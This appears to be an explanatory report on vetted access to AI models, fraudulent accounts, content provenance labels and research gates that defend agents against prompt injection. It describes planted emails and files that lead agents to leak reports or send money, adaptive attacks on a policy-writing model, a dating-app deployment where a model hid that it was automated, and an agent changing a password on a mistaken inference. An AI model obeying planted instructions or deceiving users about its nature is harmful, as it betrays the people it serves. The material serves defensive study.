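AI companies filter requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, but the filters also stop honest work. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that the legitimate work of many security professionals overlaps with what the safeguards block. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax the filters for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity has two, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a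 separate programme for biology.

| Programme | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses, and writing code that exploits them |
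| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same for critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Use of its main models for the research described in the application |

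An individual applying to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of the applicant's work. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with relevant certifications, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference.

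OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a physical security key, so a thief can't get in with a password alone. In biology, the research must fit the institution's mission, and the organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in all three tiers. By default, it keeps verified users' data and has people review automated safety flags, although some organisations are exempt from data retention. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards and forbids Daybreak users from passing their access on to customers.

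#### Compared with a certificate authority

Much of this resembles a CA's checks on a company and the person applying on its behalf, but the AI companies also ask what the applicant wants the access for. They can monitor the requests too, whereas a CA doesn't see the programs a publisher signs.

Withdrawing access is also easier than revoking a certificate, because an AI company can refuse the next request. But a user who loses access keeps the answers they have already received.

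CAs follow common rules, while each AI company sets its own. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some reasons for turning an organisation away, including the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In both cases Anthropic is judging where the answers might end up, which a CA doesn't do.

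Like CAs, AI companies make mistakes that hurt honest users. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after correcting a fault in its verification process, and apologised. It asked them to apply again but didn't guarantee approval. One user reports in the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had access for more than a month, lost it because of the fault, and then failed the new check. OpenAI didn't explain in its notice what the fault was or whether it had let in anyone who should have been refused.

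### Fraudulent accounts

The best figures on false identities concern ordinary accounts. They come from Anthropic's efforts to stop other AI companies from copying its models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese labs had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of making another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

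Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave further counts in September:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
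| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These numbers can't simply be added up, because the June and September counts for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks and some accounts carried requests for more than one lab. Anthropic, which competes with these labs, did the counting and attribution itself.

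Such accounts are hard to spot one at a time, probably because their average use isn't unusual. The June figures work out at about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a developer using a coding agent could easily exceed. Accounts that Anthropic banned early would have been busier before the ban. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. It may also ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail.

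Sometimes an attacker uses someone else's real identity. In one case in the September report, criminals used a stolen API key, a credential that lets software use a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Their requests would have appeared to come from the key's owner. Anthropic's verified-access programme limits this kind of misuse by requiring organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will no longer allow these keys from 15 December 2026.

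The account holder may also be passing on somebody else's questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed Claude's answers to the customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. Even a perfect check on the account holder would not have identified the people asking.

These counts don't measure how well the verified-access programmes keep impostors out, because the fraudulent accounts were not reported as members. Neither company has published how many impostors it has rejected or later found among its approved users. Fox Tempest probably used stolen identities to pass Microsoft's check, which suggests that some impostors would get through these programmes too.

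#### Breaking the rules and doing harm

A user who gives a false name breaches a company's terms, but the answer they get may still be harmless. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to covert, unauthorised copying through fraudulent accounts. Many of the exchanges may have been ordinary coding questions. Anthropic argues that the danger comes later, because the copied model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. That danger depends on what the other lab builds and releases, which nobody can judge from one answer.

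In Anthropic's biology cases, scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, but the company doesn't claim that they intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In a more worrying case in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned the associated accounts. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The platform also used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse, so even a lasting ban by Anthropic would have been only a partial obstacle.

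### The requester as evidence of purpose

The case for checking identity is stronger here than it was for the email agent. An explanation of how a software flaw works helps a defender fix it and an attacker exploit it. Both may ask in the same words and receive the same answer, and the company cannot see what they do next. Their identity may then be the best available evidence of how they intend to use the answer.

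Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design, because it was built to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that it can only offer the most advanced biological capabilities safely through programmes for trusted users.

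The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes an outside expert, Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who agrees that only trusted researchers should have access to such tools.

Relying on the filter alone also has a major drawback. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries to its Fable 5 model and passed them to an older one, so many harmless questions did not reach the better model.

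How much an identity check helps depends on how much more often it approves defenders than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people want a model's help analysing exploits, and 100 of them are attackers. If vetting approves 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, 5,940 defenders and 2 attackers get access, so the share of attackers falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,000. If attackers get better at passing and 30% of them are approved, the share is 1 in 199, about half what it was without vetting. In both cases, the vetting denies access to 3,960 defenders.

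Neither company has published these approval rates or any data showing that vetted access has reduced attacks or helped defenders prevent them. Anthropic's five biology cases illustrate the problem that vetting is meant to solve, but they don't test whether vetting works.

A passport shows who somebody is and may deter them from misuse, but it reveals little about their purpose. A record of finding and reporting vulnerabilities is more informative, but relying on it favours established firms over newcomers, who may have equally good reasons for asking.

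Even good evidence about a person's work has limits. A fully certified penetration tester can use a model's answer against a system whose owner never agreed to a test. People can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. And a scientist may be sincere but mistaken about what the research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Many could have honestly described a legitimate purpose on an application form.

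### Signed labels on content

A label of origin describes where content came from rather than who asked for it. The main system, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When a camera takes a picture or an AI model generates one, the software can add and sign a record of what made the file, when it was made, and how it has been edited. A program called a validator can later check the signature.

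As with signed software, a valid signature shows only that the record is unchanged. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events the record left out or establish that the scene is true.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the C2PA specifications don't fully secure even the narrower guarantee. The signature can leave some parts of a file unprotected. The researchers changed the recorded location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

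They also describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, yet months later one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature as valid. The C2PA specifications make checking for revocation optional, to protect privacy. Windows has a similar weakness when it trusts a program whose certificate it couldn't check.

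#### How often the label reaches the viewer

Users can accidentally or deliberately remove a credential by taking a screenshot, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that some social media sites remove metadata when users upload a file. A watermark hidden in the image can survive more changes and point back to the full record.

The publication Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI content. For the first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For the second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

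These figures measure visible labels, so they don't show how often the credential stayed in the file. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, attributes many of the failures to incompatible formats. Pinterest, for example, recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, which used a different version of the standard. Meta's tool recorded the origin in another kind of metadata, which LinkedIn didn't read. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, so better compatibility could fix much of the problem for companies that cooperate.

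It wouldn't help with people who remove the label on purpose. A platform could treat unlabelled files as suspicious, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would work only if genuine content carried credentials too. At present, a missing label is weak evidence that a file is suspect.

#### True labels on misleading content

An accurate label that reaches every viewer can still fail to prevent deception. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of staff standing outside a bank during a fire drill. The camera signs it with a credential that correctly gives the time and place. A newspaper can use the picture in a report about the drill, and somebody else can post it the same afternoon with a caption falsely claiming that customers are queuing to withdraw their savings. The file and its credential are identical in both cases.

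The same applies to AI content. A model may draw a chart with correct sales figures or invented ones, and the label "made with AI" is true of either chart.

Knowing a message's origin matters more when the deception is about who or what wrote it. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the personalities exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. A label on each message would have exposed the deception, but only if the studio showed the label to its users, and the studio had instructed the model never to admit that the personalities were automated.

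## Experiments on gates that use context

A verified identity or signed label doesn't show what the user wanted from a particular action. In the earlier email example, a gate needs that information to distinguish sending the report to the auditor from sending it to a stranger. Since 2025, researchers have built gates that use this information and tested them on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The tests measure both how many attacks get through and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes, because a gate that refused every tool call would stop every attack but also block ordinary work.

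### AgentDojo, the common test

Most of these tests use the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces with 74 tools in total. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
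|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The researchers avoided using an AI model as the judge because planted text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

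In 2024, the models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models that obeyed the planted text often failed at the attacker's task.

Researchers still rely on AgentDojo, which *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used as the main test for 13 models from six providers. But newer models resist its standard attacks much better. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that, with no gate, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 6.8% against one running Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark can show less about a gate as models get better at resisting the attacks without one.

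Its tasks are also fairly simple. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and more cases where outside instructions are helpful. A gate that ignored all such instructions would do badly on those cases and in many real jobs.

### Progent: rules on tools and their inputs

Progent, the gate that Shi and colleagues designed, checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs. A rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the auditor. The gate applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and refuses any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use an AI model, so planted text can't change how the gate applies its rules.

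An AI model does write the rules, however. It starts from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent works, the model can propose revisions, and a logic solver compares the old rules with the new ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other revision needs approval. Wei and Xiong's model makes a similar comparison, but between the effects of calls and not the calls themselves.

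Suppose a user asks the company's email agent for a summary of the morning's mail. The first policy has no rule for sending email, so when the stranger's message leads the agent to try to send report.pdf, the gate refuses the call to the mail tool. If the user had asked the agent to send the report to the auditor, the policy could have allowed exactly that.

A third request is difficult for all the designs in this section. The user says, "Do what the finance director asks in this morning's email," and the director has asked for report.pdf to go to the auditor. Progent's first policy can't include the auditor's address, because the model that writes the policy hasn't seen the email. Sending the report therefore requires expanding the policy. If the organisation has set Progent to deny all expansions, the gate refuses a legitimate email.

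#### Results and approvals

When GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Progent needs one extra model call to write the first policy and at least one more after each tool call to decide whether the policy may need revising.

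Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% figure doesn't test the solver's guarantee. The protection came from a model that usually wrote sensible rules. Keeping the first policy throughout the task gave a rate of 2.5%, so revision helped, probably because 94% of revisions only narrowed the rules or left them unchanged. Denying the other 6% gave the best security of the automatic settings.

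Having a person review the first policy and each expansion cut the rate to zero. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never approve a malicious address. Many real reviewers would do worse, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen those rules. Requiring approval for any update that loosens the rules stops hostile updates only if the approver notices them.

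In most of the remaining failures on ASB, an attacker's tool had a name and description similar to those of a tool the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could choose correctly without knowing which tools to trust. Checking the tool's publisher could help, since the missing information is about identity.

### Conseca: a policy written from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a gate called Conseca, which also has an AI model write a policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and whatever context the developer has declared trustworthy. In the prototype, the trusted context was usernames, email addresses and categories, the names of files and folders, and the date. The model didn't see the contents of emails or files, so text planted there couldn't influence the policy. The agent could still read everything, and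 ordinary code checked its actions against the policy.

For a request to summarise the morning's mail, Conseca would block the leak when the agent calls the mail tool, the same point at which Progent would. The finance director's request is harder because Conseca doesn't revise the policy during a task, so the model has to specify in advance who can receive email. If it allows only addresses inside the company, the gate blocks the email to the auditor. If it allows any address, the stranger can receive the report too. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limitation for any request that depends on an email's contents.

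They tested a prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 file and email tasks, running each task five times.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 |

Some of Conseca's losses came from blocking harmless steps. For example, the agent might try to create an empty summary file before writing in it, be blocked by the policy, and fail to find another way. Writing a policy also delayed each task by as much as several seconds.

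The security test used a single planted email containing an instruction to forward messages about urgent security problems to an address at the same company. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the gate blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is the right behavior, but one email is too few to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

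#### A mistake in a sample policy

The paper includes a policy for answering urgent work email that contains the kind of mistake a policy-writing model can make. The written reason for the rule is that the recipient must be one of the work users on the list. But the rule only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so it would also accept eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down".

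The gate would enforce both mistakes every time. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps automated checks, to confirm that each reason matches its rule.

### CaMeL and FIDES: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

With Progent and Conseca, the model that chooses the agent's next step still reads the stranger's email, so the gate has to catch any harmful action that results. CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included two of AgentDojo's creators, keeps the email away from that model. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that CaMeL separates planning from data processing. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call.

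If the user asks for a summary of the mail, the program has steps for reading and summarising but none for sending. The stranger's text can't add one, so CaMeL prevents the leak before the agent attempts it. If the user asks the agent to do what the finance director's email says, the necessary steps aren't yet clear at the planning stage. The planner could include a step that sends a file to whatever address the email gives. But the interpreter would have a record that the address came from an email, and a policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would block the report from being sent.

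*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

#### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent develop its plan as it works. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

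When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the hidden text. The planner can also read the text itself, but FIDES then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted.

Before a tool call, the gate can apply two rules:

- An action with consequences must result from a trusted decision.
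- Data may go only to people on its list of readers.

In the email example, the stranger's message normally stays behind its placeholder. If the planner opens it and then tries to send report.pdf, the gate blocks the send because the decision is untrusted. It also blocks the finance director's request at that step, because the planner has to open that email too.

Even a direct request to send the report to the auditor can fail if the file's label lists only company staff as readers. An organisation could drop the second rule for trusted decisions and assume that the user meant to share the file. It would then rely on the agent having understood the user correctly.

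Costa and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for requests that depend on untrusted text. The second model could be limited to answering yes or no to a question such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The planner could then act on the answer, which is too short to contain a planted instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word answer can still have serious consequences. If the question is whether somebody has approved a confidential draft for release, a "yes" from the wrong source is enough to cause a leak.

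#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without a gate. With the rules in force, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or one that used FIDES's placeholders. The placeholders let the agent finish more of its work under the rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

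| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES therefore completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. Even with its rules switched off, it averaged only 60.6%, so about 24 of those points were lost without the gate refusing anything. GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model should reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

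A stronger model can't recover everything. The researchers classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. In banking, for example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. FIDES refuses the payment by design, because the instructions in the file could direct the money to a thief.

The perfect security score depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels relied on knowing in advance where the attacks would come from. A company would have to decide which sources to trust, and an attack through a source it wrongly trusted could pass the first rule.

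A planted message could still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, which FIDES would deliver as requested. FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of action, as when an agent avoids Thursday because of a secret merger.

### Why Progent loses fewer tasks

On the same benchmark with the same model, Progent lost almost no ordinary tasks, while FIDES lost many. In Progent's main test, the policy model could read an untrusted file with payment instructions and propose a rule allowing the payment, and Progent approved the rule automatically. FIDES would block the payment however convincing the file was. Progent completes more tasks because it lets a model, which can be wrong, decide which outside instructions to follow.

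A 1.0% success rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly, because some combinations of task and attack may succeed far more often than others.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence against any one attack, so a fair test needs attackers who adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including one that told the policy model to allow the tools the attacker needed and another that a program generated. The attacks' success rate rose only slightly. This result is encouraging, but a real attacker may have more time and a stronger motive than the people who designed the gate.

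The test of FIDES used one fixed type of attack. FIDES's rules don't depend on how an attacker words a message, so clever wording is less of a threat than wrong labels or a tool that bypasses the gate.

### Owner-Harm: harms that depend on whose agent it is

In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) study harm to the organisation that runs an agent. They argue that a classifier must miss some of this harm if it doesn't know what the organisation owns, whom it trusts and what it has authorized. Forwarding a file to a particular address may be normal for one company and a leak for another, but a classifier that sees only the action must classify it the same way for both.

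This proves only that the classifier must make some mistake. It could avoid missing a harm by flagging every such email, but it would then wrongly block the first company's. The argument is a special case of the error limit described earlier.

Their own gate, Nous, combines 46 fixed rules, a set of checks on files and sequences of calls, and an AI model that judges doubtful actions. They compared it with a general-purpose AI model that only answered whether an action was harmful. The two tests were AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests such as fraud and cybercrime, and AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals.

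| Test | Harm caught by Nous | Harm caught by the general model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, 176 harmful cases | 100% | 62.7% |
| AgentDojo, 27 attacker goals | 14.8% | 59.3% |

Nous caught only 4 of the 27 goals. With so few goals, the margin of error is wide (5.9% to 32.5%), but the drop from 100% is far too large to be chance. Zhang and Jiang attribute it mainly to the fixed rules, which they had derived from AgentHarm. Harmful actions in AgentHarm often involve running system commands, while AgentDojo's attackers use ordinary tools for sending money and email. On their own, the rules caught one of the AgentDojo attackers' goals.

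The comparison with the general model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 59.3% doesn't show how many attacks that model would stop as a gate. On AgentDojo, the researchers gave the general model a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's tool call. A goal such as sending as much money as possible to an attacker is easier to recognise as harmful than a payment to an unfamiliar account. They also give no false-alarm rate for the general model on AgentDojo, and on AgentHarm it wrongly flagged 16% of harmless cases.

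Zhang and Jiang also say that AgentDojo's tool filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need, stopped only about 14.8% of banking attacks. Costa and colleagues found that the same defence cut successful banking attacks from 48 to 10, so Nous probably doesn't match it.

#### Giving the gate more context

In a small follow-up test, giving Nous the user's goal as well didn't help. Nous caught 1 of 12 attacks (8.3%), compared with 14.8% before, but 12 cases are too few to show that the extra information did harm. Zhang and Jiang suggest that the gate needs to compare the goal with the action explicitly. They estimate that this could raise the catch rate to between 40% and 60%, but they haven't tested it.

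They also wrote 300 harmful scenarios specific to an agent's owner. Nous caught 85.3% of them and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 150 harmless ones. The researchers call this result diagnostic because they built the scenarios after tuning the system, and one researcher did all the labelling.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Almost all of these experiments involve a malicious instruction, so they provide much less evidence about an agent that misunderstands its user or does something harmful that nobody asked for.

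In one case from FIDES's banking test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious without reading the payment's description, and changed the password. The gate allowed this because the amount came from trusted data, and its labels track only where information came from, not whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it. AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but an agent that reasons this way could also change a password after an ordinary rent payment.

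Rules about tools can limit the damage from such mistakes. If a policy for summarising mail doesn't allow sending any, the gate will block an outgoing email whether the agent was deceived or confused. But the policy can't prevent mistakes within the actions it allows, and in these tests neither Progent nor FIDES checks an agent's written replies. Zhang and Jiang cite Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a customer refund terms that the airline hadn't authorized, and a chatbot can make such a promise without calling a tool.

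### What an agent was still able to do

Zhou and Zhang argue that a test should examine both what an agent did and what unauthorized effects it could still have caused. Suppose two agents each summarise 100 mailboxes without leaking anything, but one can only read mail while the other can also send it to anyone. A test that counts only leaks would give them the same score, even though a planted message could do far more damage if it fooled the second agent.

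Counting unused permissions gives a better comparison, but it can miss unnecessary risk in the plan itself. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that could prepare a report either by analyzing records on the company's own computers or by sending them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may use every permission it receives, so it appears to have no excess permissions. But if the first plan produces an equally good report, the company never needed to share the records. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend comparing different ways of doing the same task.

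The survey covers several 2026 designs that go further than those of 2025. Prudentia takes data restrictions into account when planning, to reduce unnecessary requests for approval. APPA lets an agent continue blocked work in an isolated branch. LLMbda provides machine-checked proofs, within its mathematical model, about how much changes in protected data can affect what an observer sees. The survey compares what these systems control and the assumptions they depend on, but gives few measurements of their performance.

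Zhou and Zhang propose that future benchmarks specify exactly what each user has authorized, then change conditions while the agent works, for example by withdrawing a permission or making a service time out. The benchmarks would record every access and transfer, along with permissions the agent held but didn't use. An agent that safely summarized a user's mail would still lose marks if it had permission to send the whole mailbox to a stranger. The benchmarks would also count the legitimate plans the gate refused and the times it interrupted the user.
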